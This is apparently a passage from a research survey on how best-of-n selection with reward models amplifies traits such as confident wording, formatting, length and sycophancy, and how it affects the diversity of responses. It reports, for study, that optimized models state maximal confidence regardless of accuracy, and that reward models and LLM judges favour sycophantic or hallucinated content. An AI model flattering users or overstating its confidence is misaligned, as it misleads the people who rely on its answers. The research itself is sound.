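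These gaps may not be the same size for complete answers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 5.89 points means a plain opening should beat a hedged one 99.7% of the time. In Fein and colleagues' tests of complete answers, DeBERTa scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher in 27 to 39% of pairs.

Human preferences show a similar but much weaker pattern. In the datasets used to train this reward model, Zhou and colleagues found hedges in 4.47% of preferred responses and 5.02% of rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly less common in preferred responses (2.72% compared with 2.95%). They conclude that annotators were biased against doubt rather than in favour of certainty. The counts don't control for quality, though, so some hedged responses may have lost because they were worse.

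Removing a hedge is enough to make an answer sound confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions with the opening words of a computer's answer and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People chose to rely on it nearly 90% of the time after a plain opening, about as often as after an expression of certainty. After a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

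### Stated confidence levels

Reward models also favour higher stated confidence when it carries no information. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to responses from RewardBench, along with an instruction explaining the scale. When two copies of a response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score. This held for responses that the benchmark marks as preferred and for those it marks as rejected. The bias was weaker without the instruction.

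Fein and colleagues ran a related test on newer reward models, with the labels "low", "medium" and "high". For each question, they recorded which label earned the correct answer the highest reward, and whether the reward model had ranked that answer above the alternatives. The rank correlation between the two was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.27 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 0.07 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and practically zero for DeBERTa. The larger recent models therefore rewarded high confidence somewhat more on questions where they ranked the correct answer first. But Skywork-Llama-8B, which had the highest correlation, also had the second-largest penalty for hedging, so a reward model can score confidence labels fairly sensibly and still give a correct answer less reward for expressing doubt.

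Training can turn a preference for high confidence into extreme overconfidence. Leng and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 with PPO and an ordinary reward model, and asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. On GSM8K, when the model had to answer without showing its working, its accuracy was 10.5% and its calibration error was 89.5 points. These add up to 100, as they would if the model gave every answer the maximum confidence score. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the error rose from 46 to 55 points after training, although accuracy also rose slightly.

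When none of the training prompts asked for a confidence score, PPO reduced the calibration error on four of the six test sets. The reward model's bias towards high confidence scores probably matters most when the responses include such scores. Once training has pushed every response to the top of the confidence scale, best-of-n can no longer select for stated confidence because the responses don't differ in it.

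### From the reward model's preference to selected answers

Selection amplifies confidence only if the pool contains both confident and hedged answers and the reward model still prefers confident answers among the highest-scoring ones. Neither condition is guaranteed. In the formatting experiments, tests on matched pairs overestimated the effect of selection on bold text and predicted the wrong direction for exclamation marks.

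Hedged answers may also be too rare for selection to change much. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine language models from 2023 exam questions in the standard format, only 5% of answers expressed certainty or doubt. In that setting, selection could reduce the share of hedged answers by at most 5 percentage points. When the prompt asked the models to express certainty or doubt, 65% of answers did. Selection could therefore have its largest effect in applications that ask the model to say how sure it is.

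Selection could damage calibration without changing accuracy. Suppose half of the base policy's answers claim 90% confidence and the other half hedge and claim 50%, but both kinds are right 70% of the time. The average stated confidence is then also 70%. Suppose too that the reward model's scores are unrelated to correctness, and that the share of confident answers rises linearly from zero at the bottom of the ranking to 100% at the top. In the earlier notation, p(u) = u, so the confident share after selection is n/(n + 1).

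| n | Confident share | Average stated confidence | Accuracy, both kinds right 70% of the time | Accuracy, confident 85% and hedged 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 80% | 82% | 70% | 79% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 87.6% | 70% | 83.2% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 89.4% | 70% | 84.5% |
| 1,024 | 99.9% | 90% | 70% | 85% |

If confident and hedged answers are equally accurate, the average stated confidence of the answers selected at n = 16 exceeds their accuracy by 17.6 points. Expected calibration error would not reveal the change, because confident answers are 20 points overconfident and hedged ones 20 points underconfident, which makes the error 20 points at every n. An experiment on best-of-n should therefore also report average stated confidence.

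Readers would also check fewer answers. Suppose they rely on 90% of confident answers and 10% of hedged ones, roughly as in the study by Zhou and colleagues. At n = 16, the share of questions on which they accept a wrong answer then rises from 15% to 26%, and the share on which they accept a correct answer rises from 35% to 60%.

### When selecting for confidence improves accuracy

The last column of the table shows the opposite case, in which confident answers are right more often than hedged ones. Here the same preference raises accuracy from 70% to 83.2% at n = 16. If scores are unrelated to correctness among answers of the same kind, the change in accuracy is

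rise in the confident share × (accuracy of confident answers − accuracy of hedged answers).

Accuracy stays flat when the difference in brackets is zero and falls when it is negative. The difference could be negative on a question about a popular misconception, where the base policy may state the wrong answer confidently and hedge the right one. If hedged answers were right 85% of the time and confident ones 55%, accuracy would drop to 56.8% at n = 16.

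As with length, only differences between answers to the same question affect selection. Zhou and colleagues found that answers expressing certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32% of the time, but these figures combine results from different questions and models, so they don't show whether selecting for confidence would help.

The clearest case for selecting by confidence uses the model's token probabilities rather than its words. As *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (2025) notes, best-of-n can use a confidence estimate in place of a reward model's score. One such estimate, from *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025), measures how far the model's predictions are from treating every token as equally likely. For a response of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, it is

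self-certainty = −(1/(T·V)) × sum of log(V·p),

where p is the probability of each vocabulary token at each position. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, a 50–50 prediction gives 0 and a 90–10 prediction gives 0.51. In the experiments, this measure separated correct from incorrect samples better than the alternatives and gave the best accuracy in larger pools. A reward model normally sees only the text, so its preference for confident wording doesn't bring the same benefit unless the wording reflects what the model knows.

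The evidence is mixed on whether confident wording indicates a correct answer. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that stated confidence was less informative than agreement among several samples, but that combining the two worked better than agreement alone. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites newer findings that stated confidence changes with the prompt and the response scale, and can be largely independent of the answer.

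Leng and colleagues measured how often a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, counting ties as half. A score of 50% means that stated confidence is no better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Before PPO, their Llama model scored between 52% and 61% for direct answers on the six test sets. After the training that included requests for confidence scores, it scored between 50% and 52%. Selecting for stated confidence would therefore hardly improve accuracy.

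Drawing more samples can't fix overconfidence when a system accepts only answers that claim a minimum confidence. If the minimum is 80% and the true chance of being right is 60%, every accepted answer overstates its chance by at least 20 points. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) proves that no number of samples or selection rule removes this conflict between meeting the minimum and reporting confidence accurately.

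## Which traits grow fastest, and does the order hold across reward models?

Researchers have not established a general ranking. None of the studies cited here tracks length, formatting, agreement and confidence together in the same pool of samples as n grows. Studies that compare several traits find that the order depends on the reward model and the task. The most consistent result is that three quite different reward models favoured bold text more than length.

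### Two scales for comparing traits

We can't rank traits by raw percentages, because they depend on where each trait starts and how researchers measure it. Adding 42 words makes a 200-word answer 21% longer but a 1,000-word answer only 4% longer. A trait that rises from 1% to 5% of responses becomes five times as common but gains only 4 percentage points. Bold text gained 9.1 points in the best-of-n experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a relative increase of only 21%.

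One way to compare traits is to divide the change in each trait's average by its standard deviation among the base policy's responses to the same prompt. For a yes-or-no trait present in a share q of responses, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), so a rise from 1% to 5% is 0.40 standard deviations. The rise in bold text is about 0.18, which is probably too low because it uses the variation across all prompts, and that is larger than the variation within one prompt. Under the normal approximation, the shift on this scale is ρ × m(n), where ρ is the trait's correlation with reward, so traits rank by that correlation at every n.

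The other scale is the change in share per doubling of n. A doubling is a natural unit of selection because, beyond small pools, each one adds about the same KL divergence. Over the eight doublings from 1 response to 256, bold text gained an average of 1.1 points per doubling and lists gained 0.9.

The two scales can disagree because a rare trait has a small standard deviation, which makes any gain measured against it look large. A comparison should therefore give both figures and the values of n.

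### Common traits grow early and rare ones late

A short argument shows what controls the gain from a doubling. Split a pool of 2n responses into two halves of n. The winner of the whole pool is whichever of the two half-winners scores higher. Each half-winner has the trait with probability s, the trait's share at pool size n. If both have it or both lack it, the overall winner does too. They differ with probability 2s(1 − s), and in that case the one with the trait wins with some probability W. The share at 2n is therefore s² + 2s(1 − s)W, and subtracting s gives

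gain from doubling n = s(1 − s)(2W − 1).

This is the earlier formula for pools of two, applied to winners instead of ordinary responses. The factor s(1 − s) is small when a trait is rare or nearly universal. The factor 2W − 1 measures how strongly the reward model favours the trait among responses that win a pool of n. Since s(1 − s) is at most 1/4, no trait can gain more than 25 percentage points in one doubling.

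The table shows the gains, in percentage points, if the reward model always ranks responses with the trait above those without it.

| Share before selection | From n = 1 to 2 | From 8 to 16 | From 64 to 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 7.1 | 24.9 |
| 10% | 9.0 | 24.5 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 95% | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The reward model favours all four traits equally, but which one grows fastest depends on n. For a trait with a small original share q, growth peaks when n is about 0.69/q.

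A weakly rewarded common trait can also grow faster than a rare one at first and more slowly later. Suppose half of the responses have a trait and W is 55%. The trait gains about 2.5 percentage points in each of the first few doublings of n. The 1% trait in the table gains less than that in each doubling up to n = 4, but it gains 3.8 points between n = 4 and n = 8.

Bold text gained 1.1 points per doubling, far below the limit of 25. If its share were the same on every prompt, that gain would mean a W of only about 52%.

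### Which features sway human comparisons

Sharma and colleagues measured many traits on a single scale, but for human choices rather than for responses selected by best-of-n. They asked GPT-4 to compare the responses in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of the Anthropic data on 24 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and humour. They report a combined effect for two of these features, agreement with views the user states and agreement with views the user implies, which leaves 23.

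They then fitted a logistic regression to the human choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …)).

Each φ is 1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature. With 23 features, the regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, close to the roughly 72% that a 52-billion-parameter preference model achieved after training on the same data.

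No single feature had a large effect. The strongest, with a weight of 0.24, raised the probability of a response being preferred from 50% to about 56%. Effects can add up, though, and a response ahead on three features this strong would be preferred 67% of the time.

Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but it did not always rank first, even within one dataset. The researchers refitted the regression six times, each time leaving out a different sixth of the data, and also removed features one at a time. In some of these tests, an authoritative tone predicted the choice better than matching the user's views did.

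The ranking is limited evidence about best-of-n for three reasons. The list of features doesn't include word count, so some of the effect attributed to features such as "informative" and "rigorous" may be due to length. The coding records which response has more of a feature but not how much more. The regression describes ordinary pairs of responses, whereas W in the formula above concerns the winners of whole pools.

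### Five traits in matched pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested reward models directly on length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For each trait, they used 100 queries and had a language model rewrite an answer to add the trait, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions with each other so that both would contain whatever quirks rewriting introduces.

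Four reward models built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 scored the pairs, and each pair also received three human judgments. The reported skew is how often a model gives the higher score to the version with more of the trait, and the miscalibration rate is how often the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

Structure had the highest skew. The reward models scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the longer version. But people preferred the structured version about as often as the reward models did, so structure had the lowest miscalibration rate of the five traits, at 12.6%. Jargon and vagueness had the highest miscalibration rates, both above 50%.

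The miscalibration rates need careful interpretation because they depend on how often the reward model and the human majority each choose the version with the trait. If their choices were independent, they would disagree on only 19% of pairs if each chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, but on 50% if each chose the sycophantic version half the time. The observed rate for sycophancy was 40.6%, even though reward models and people chose the sycophantic version at similar rates overall. Much of that disagreement is about which sycophantic answers to prefer, and it doesn't show that reward models favor sycophancy more than people do.

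Across all five traits, the amount of the trait correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with human choices on the same pairs. The training data may explain part of this. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the response with a list or similar structure 65.5% of the time when only one response had it, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had it. Small imbalances like the one for jargon could teach a reward model to favour the trait.

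The researchers also tested three general-purpose language models as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These judges chose the sycophantic version roughly 75 to 85% of the time. People chose it about half the time, and the reward models slightly less often. Replacing one of these reward models with a language model judge would probably move sycophancy up the ranking.

All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, so their agreement is weak evidence about reward models trained on other data. Skew is also a poor predictor of growth in real pools, as the earlier results for bold text show.

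### Several traits in the same pools

The formatting measurements by Shinoda and colleagues allow a comparison closer to best-of-n. Three reward models scored pools of five responses, and the researchers recorded how often the highest-scoring response had more of each trait than the lowest-scoring one. Under the normal approximation, this frequency gives the correlation between trait and reward, and multiplying that correlation by m(16) gives the expected shift at n = 16. The table shows these shifts in standard deviations.

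| Reward model | Characters | Paragraph breaks | Exclamation marks | Bold markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| FsfairX | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| INF-ORM | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.46 |

Bold text grows fastest or second fastest with every reward model, and it always grows faster than length. Exclamation marks grow fastest with GRM and slowest with FsfairX. Length grows second fastest with FsfairX and slowest with the other two reward models.

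The order within each row is more reliable than the sizes. The original comparison left out ties, which must be common for exclamation marks and bold text because many responses contain neither. The estimates for these two traits therefore apply mainly to pools where the trait varies. Zhang and colleagues observed a rise of 0.18 standard deviations for bold text in a much larger pool, which suggests that the true shifts are smaller.

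Agreement and confidence can't yet be placed in this order. Selection raises agreement on some prompts and lowers it on others, so the average change is probably small even where the change on individual prompts is large. Most reward models penalise hedging heavily in matched pairs. If the same is true in pools of samples, confidence would rank near the top, but the experiments cited here have not measured it in pools.

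Correlations between traits complicate any ranking of how fast they grow. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. After controlling for the model and the prompt, responses that endorsed the poster were on average 124.5 characters shorter than other responses. Best-of-n selection with a reward model that scores longer responses higher would therefore tend to pick fewer endorsements on prompts like these.

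This effect can cause selection to reduce a trait that the reward model favors. Suppose that length, agreement and reward each have a standard deviation of 1, and that the correlation between length and agreement is −0.3. Suppose too that the reward model adds 0.3 points per unit of length and 0.05 per unit of agreement, and that the rest of the score is unrelated to either trait. The correlation between agreement and reward is then 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.3 = −0.04. At n = 64, selected responses would be 0.67 standard deviations longer and 0.09 standard deviations less agreeable. If length and agreement were uncorrelated in the base policy, selection with the same reward model would raise agreement by 0.12 standard deviations.

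The order can change with the base policy even when the reward model stays the same. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing at least two base policies, with best-of-n or a short training run, and reporting the changes in length, confidence and sycophancy together. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward model biases and found none that measured how confident the optimized responses were.

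### Equally accurate reward models, different winners

Reward models that look interchangeable in ordinary tests can select different responses. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five versions at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each version five times for each of three tasks, giving 25 reward models per size for each task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without contradicting them.

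The reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on held-out test data. At the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, 69.2% on assistant answers and 91.3% on factual consistency, with standard deviations below one percentage point.

Eisenstein and colleagues then used one reward model to pick a winner from a pool and scored that winner with the others. The table shows the results for the largest reward models on Reddit summaries. "Same run" means that two reward models share a pretrained T5 and differ only in fine-tuning.

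| n | Winner's score from the selecting model | Score from a model of the same run | Score from a model of another run | Same winner, same run | Same winner, another run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 86% | 78% |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 | 57% | 40% |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 43% | 26% |

At n = 64, two reward models from different runs chose the same summary only 26% of the time, though this is far above the 1.6% expected from random choice. For assistant answers at n = 32, the figure was 34.5%.

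Reward models from other runs measured the winner's gain at 76% of what the selecting model measured, both at n = 2 and at n = 64, which suggests that the models do not diverge more as selection gets stronger. The normal approximation predicts this if two reward models' scores have a correlation of 0.76 within a prompt. With that correlation, they should also agree on the better of two summaries about 78% of the time, as they did. They choose the same winner less often in larger pools because more responses have a chance of ranking first, and a small difference in scoring is enough to change the winner.

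Two reward models can choose different responses and still favour the same traits, for example by selecting two different long summaries. They can also agree broadly on quality but differ on a trait. If two reward models' scores correlate at 0.76, and length correlates at 0.3 with the first model's scores, then length's correlation with the second model's scores could be anywhere from −0.39 to 0.85. General agreement between reward models is therefore almost no evidence that a trait will grow at the same rate under both, or even in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues did not report the traits of the responses that best-of-n selected, so their experiment doesn't show whether the same traits grow under different reward models.

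### Errors that reward models share

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five reward models into an ensemble by taking the mean, median, or minimum of their scores, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalises responses on which the models disagree. They judged the selected responses with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences.

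Ensembles of reward models improve best-of-n selection, and they help more when their members come from separate pretraining runs. On Reddit summaries at n = 64, the response chosen by a single reward model of the largest size beat an unselected summary 85.3% of the time. The win rate rose to 87.3% with the mean of five models from one pretraining run, and to 90.0% with five models from different runs. For assistant answers at n = 32, the corresponding rates were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%. A separate judge, PaLM 2, also preferred the ensembles' choices to those of single reward models on both tasks.

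Ensembling did not remove the preferences that all the members shared. The researchers found five such patterns, all in policies trained by reinforcement learning. The table separates them from the best-of-n results.

| Task | Measured with best-of-n | Found in policies trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Agreement on the winner, scores and win rates | Summaries became about twice as long and copied passages about twice as long from the post |
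| Assistant answers | Agreement on the winner, scores and win rates | About half of the answers became lists |
| Factually consistent news summaries | No results | Summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers |

Length moved in opposite directions on the two summarization tasks, so no ranking of traits can hold across both. Annotators slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries, and training exaggerated that preference. A reward for factual consistency shortens summaries instead, because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contradict the article.

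The growth in lists is harder to explain from the preference data. Only about 8% of responses in that data matched the list pattern, with little difference between preferred and rejected responses. Yet optimizing against three of the five reward models, or against the ensemble, raised the share to around 50%. Counting how often a trait appears in preferred responses can therefore miss a preference that becomes important under optimization.

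These patterns may be weaker under best-of-n. If the base policy produced lists 8% of the time on every prompt, it would take at least 9 samples per prompt for half of the selected responses to be lists, even if the reward model always ranked a list first. But the direction should be the same if the reward models also prefer lists among the base policy's own responses.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles miss these errors because all the members extrapolate in the same way when responses look unlike the training data. Averaging can't remove an error that all the members share. Suppose each reward model's error has two independent parts, one common to all five members and one unique to each, and that each part has a variance of 0.5. Averaging the five reduces the variance of the unique part to 0.1 but leaves the common part at 0.5, so the total falls only from 1.0 to 0.6. Subtracting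 the standard deviation of the members' scores doesn't correct the common part either, because that part causes no disagreement.

### Finding biases that nobody listed

Every ranking above covers only the traits that researchers thought to measure, and researchers still discover some traits by testing their own suspicions. Fein and colleagues found that reward models can favour the style of particular language models and can be sensitive to the order of answers. The style preference matters less in ordinary best-of-n, where every response comes from the same model.

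Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose possible biases in plain words and refine them over repeated rounds. The method recovered known biases and found new ones. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open-weight reward model, often wrongly favoured responses with redundant spacing or hallucinated content.

These two biases would probably affect best-of-n at different values of n. On a hard factual question, many samples may contain invented details, so selection could amplify them at small n. Redundant spacing is presumably rare in ordinary output, so selection could make it common only when n is very large.

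*RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for how the reward model RM-Mistral-7B had scored 50 pairs of responses, then filtered them by testing altered responses. Six candidate biases remained, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and quantified uncertainty. The last is surprising because most reward models heavily penalise verbal hedges. A numerical estimate of uncertainty may sound more expert than "I'm not sure", but 50 pairs scored by one reward model are too few to establish this.

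*UNMASK* (2026) looks for shortcuts in the preference data instead, and found different cues in different sections of RewardBench 2. Apologetic refusals were the strongest cue in the safety section, where they multiplied the odds of one label by 161. Instructional openings were a cue in the mathematics section, and Markdown headers were a cue in the factuality section. In the section that tests whether answers stay on topic, length and formatting marked the rejected responses. The researchers did not check whether any reward model had learned these cues, but the differences suggest that reward models could learn to favour a trait on one kind of prompt and penalise it on another.

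*BiasReducer*, a method for correcting reward models, re-ranks traits for every new dataset by how much each one influences the scores.

Other methods use a model's own mistakes to find its weaknesses. *BiasScope* (2026) does this for language models acting as judges. It adds known biases to responses, prompts the judge to explain its wrong choices, and uses a second model to look for further biases in those explanations. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) use a reward model to search for its own failures, without a preset list of traits.

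A bias that such methods find may hardly grow under selection, because it may be too rare in the pool or may stop mattering among the best responses. Researchers could test this by using the same kind of search to compare winners with randomly chosen responses from the same pools, at several values of n. The search would then find the traits that selection increases, including any that the reward model doesn't favour directly but that occur alongside the ones it does.

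## Do selected responses become more alike as n grows?

If no scores tie, repeated runs of best-of-n on the same prompt will all select the same response once n is large enough. Ordinary pools are far too small for this when answers are longer than a few words, though a template such as a stock opening can appear in most selected responses within a few dozen samples. Responses to different prompts don't have to become more alike, and two experiments that compared them, with pools of 2, 16 and 64, found little change.

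### Three kinds of diversity

Diversity within the pool is how much the n responses to one prompt differ from each other. Selection can't change it, because the base policy generates the responses before they are scored.

Run-to-run diversity is the variety among the answers that best-of-n returns when it runs repeatedly on one prompt, with a new pool of samples each time. It matters when one person asks for another version of a story, or when a thousand people ask for the same thing. Selection must reduce this kind of diversity if n is large enough.

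Diversity across prompts, the variety among answers to different prompts, falls only if the selected answers share more features, such as an opening phrase or a layout. Even if each prompt got the same answer every time, a recipe would still differ from a poem.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, call diversity between runs on the same prompt "per-input" and diversity across prompts "across-input". Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, distinguish variety among the candidates from variety over a whole dataset, and write that best-of-n reduces variety among the candidates by definition. This is true only in the sense that the user sees one candidate instead of n, since the pool of candidates is as varied as before.

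### How a template takes over

Suppose that 5% of the base policy's responses follow a template, such as praise for the question followed by a numbered list, and that these score above all others. Best-of-n then returns a templated response whenever the pool contains one, which happens with probability

1 − 0.95^n.

A single run returns the template 56% of the time at n = 16 and 96% at n = 64. Two separate runs both return it 31% of the time at n = 16 and 93% at n = 64.

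The table compares this case with two milder ones. In the middle column, the template appears in 10% of responses to half of the prompts and never appears for the rest, so its overall share still starts at 5%. In the last column, it appears in 5% of responses to every prompt, but responses with the template score only one standard deviation higher on average than those without it, and both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width.

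| n | Always ranks first, 5% on every prompt | Always ranks first, 10% on half of prompts | Scores one standard deviation higher on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | 17% | 10% |
| 16 | 56% | 41% | 19% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% | 29% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 50% | 51% |

A template therefore quickly becomes dominant among selected responses only if it appears on most prompts and reliably scores higher than all other responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n can return only what the base policy produces, so the template also has to be reasonably common.

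### How close ordinary pools come to a single answer

The same calculation explains why repeated runs almost always return the same response when n is large enough. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length can produce only finitely many responses. If the reward model stays fixed and no scores tie, exactly one of them has the highest score. Beirami and colleagues line up the responses from lowest to highest reward and give each one a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 as wide as its probability. Best-of-n picks n random points on the line and returns the response under the rightmost point. As n grows, at least one point becomes almost certain to land in the highest-scoring response's stretch, however narrow it is.

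This can take an enormous number of samples. If the top response has a probability of one in a million, best-of-n needs about 693,000 samples to have an even chance of returning it, and a particular answer of several paragraphs is usually much rarer than that. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyzes a simplified model in which tokens are independent and the reward is the average of their individual scores. In this model, nearly all long responses have similar rewards, so the number of samples needed for a given gain in reward grows exponentially with length. If 100 samples are enough for a 50-token response, a 100-token response needs roughly 10,000.

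The KL formula gives a rough idea of how much variety remains in between. If all the base policy's responses to a prompt are equally likely, the KL divergence equals the drop in entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread. The effective number of responses then falls by a factor of e^KL, which is about 6 at n = 16, 24 at n = 64 and 377 at n = 1,024. If the base policy had a million equally likely responses, selection at n = 1,024 would still leave the equivalent of about 2,700.

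The selected responses all score highly, but they don't necessarily resemble one another. If a prompt has good answers in many styles and the reward model scores them about equally, the selected responses remain varied. If the reward model gives its highest scores to one style, they can look alike long before they become identical. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes work on image generation in which high-scoring samples cluster along the direction of a reward model's bias.

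When several responses tie for the highest score, repeated runs converge on that group instead of on one answer.

### Selection can increase variety at first

Selected responses can become less alike before they become more alike as n grows. Suppose that 90% of responses to a prompt give one kind of answer and 10% give another, and that the rarer kind always scores higher. Without selection, two responses give the same kind of answer 82% of the time. With selection, this falls to 55% at n = 4 and 51% at n = 8, because the two kinds become almost equally common. It then rises to 70% at n = 16 and 99.8% at n = 64.

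If the reward model favours the common kind instead, selected answers become more alike as soon as n increases. At n = 2, two selected answers are of the same kind 98% of the time.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves a general version of this for a related method, which multiplies the probability of each problem-solving strategy by a factor that grows exponentially with the strategy's reward. Entropy initially rises if and only if reward and the log of the original probability have a negative covariance, which roughly means that better strategies tend to be rarer.

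Reward models may more often favour the common answer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to prefer responses to which a base model assigns high probability, even among responses matched for correctness. Even a reward model that learned those preferences perfectly would favour conventional answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found, across 26,000 open-ended queries, that single models repeat themselves and different models give strikingly similar answers. According to *The One-Word Census* (2026), the same study found that reward models and language model judges favour these typical outputs.

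A trait can become more common without making answers more alike. In the formatting experiment by Zhang and colleagues, bold text and lists both became more common between n = 1 and n = 256. But the chance that two randomly chosen answers either both had bold text or both lacked it fell slightly, from 51.0% to 50.1%, because the share with bold text moved closer to half. The same chance for lists rose from 51.0% to 54.1% because the share with lists moved further from half, so by this measure answers became slightly more alike only in their use of lists.

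### What the usual measures miss

Most studies measure diversity by comparing words or by comparing numerical representations of meaning.

| Measure | How it works | More diverse when | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | Number of different words divided by the total number of words | Higher | Word order and structure; it also falls as the text gets longer |
| Distinct n-grams | Number of different sequences of n words divided by the total number of such sequences | Higher | Shared ideas or structure in different words |
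| Self-BLEU | Average overlap between each response's short word sequences and those of the other responses | Lower | Paraphrases and shared structure |
| Embedding distance | 1 minus the average cosine similarity between vectors that represent the responses' meanings | Higher | A shared layout, especially when the topics differ |

(In "distinct n-grams", n is the length of a word sequence, not the size of the pool.)

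The openings "Good question! Here are three tips." and "Interesting idea! Consider these four suggestions." both praise the user and then introduce a list, but they have no words in common. They therefore get the highest possible diversity scores on type-token ratio and distinct n-grams, and show no overlap on self-BLEU. If one response goes on to discuss gardening and the other tax, their embeddings will probably be far apart too.

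The measures can also react to changes that have nothing to do with convergence. Longer texts repeat more words, so selecting longer answers lowers the type-token ratio even if the answers are no more alike. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) describes expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams as correcting for length and vocabulary size. Self-BLEU depends on how researchers split the text. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) compared text from language models before and after nine rounds of training on model output. Self-BLEU showed no consistent change when the researchers split the text at line breaks, but fell in every run when they split it into blocks of 50 tokens. Distinct n-grams hardly changed, although the vocabulary shrank by about 43% and the models used the remaining words more evenly.

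Convergence on one method of solving a problem is also easy to miss, because the wording of the outputs can become more varied at the same time. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* gives an example in which strategy entropy fell from 2.77 to 2.14 while token entropy rose from 6.85 to 7.27.

Two papers test for templates more directly. *Loyal Agents* (2026) calculates the share of texts that begin with the most common five-word opening, which was 2.9% in one set of 6,700 user queries. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) labels the tactics in each reply and looks for recurring sequences. A few sequences described most of the models' replies, and they also fitted a second dataset that the researchers had not used to find them. This method can detect a shared plan even when every sentence is worded differently.

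Similarity that the prompt requires shouldn't count against the responses. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive writing, found that for one email prompt, 78% of the 18 models it tested began their responses with the same five tokens. Many of the repeated openings in its email tasks were greetings to the named recipient, which are appropriate in an email. *RISE-RL* (2026) asks a language model to compare two sets of six stories on organisation, perspective, tone and imagery, ignoring similarities imposed by the prompt. A judge like this can detect shared structure, but its verdict depends on which differences it counts as meaningful.

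### Measurements of best-of-n output

Kirk and colleagues compared best-of-n with its base policy and with a policy trained by PPO on the same kind of reward, using the task of summarizing Reddit posts. They measured diversity with adjusted distinct n-grams, embedding distance and a count of contradictions between responses. With 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models, best-of-16 summaries of different posts were about as varied in wording and meaning as unselected ones, or more varied. The contradiction measure did not differ meaningfully.

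They also tested best-of-64 on five sizes of an older model family, OPT. Selected answers to different posts were slightly less diverse than unselected ones at every size and on all three measures, usually by only 0.01 to 0.03. The table shows the results for the largest size, with 6.7 billion parameters.

| Comparison | Measure | Base policy | Best-of-64 | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers to one post | Adjusted distinct n-grams | 0.79 | not reported | 0.07 |
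| Repeated answers to one post | Embedding distance | 0.45 | not reported | 0.06 |
| Answers to different posts | Adjusted distinct n-grams | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Answers to different posts | Embedding distance | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

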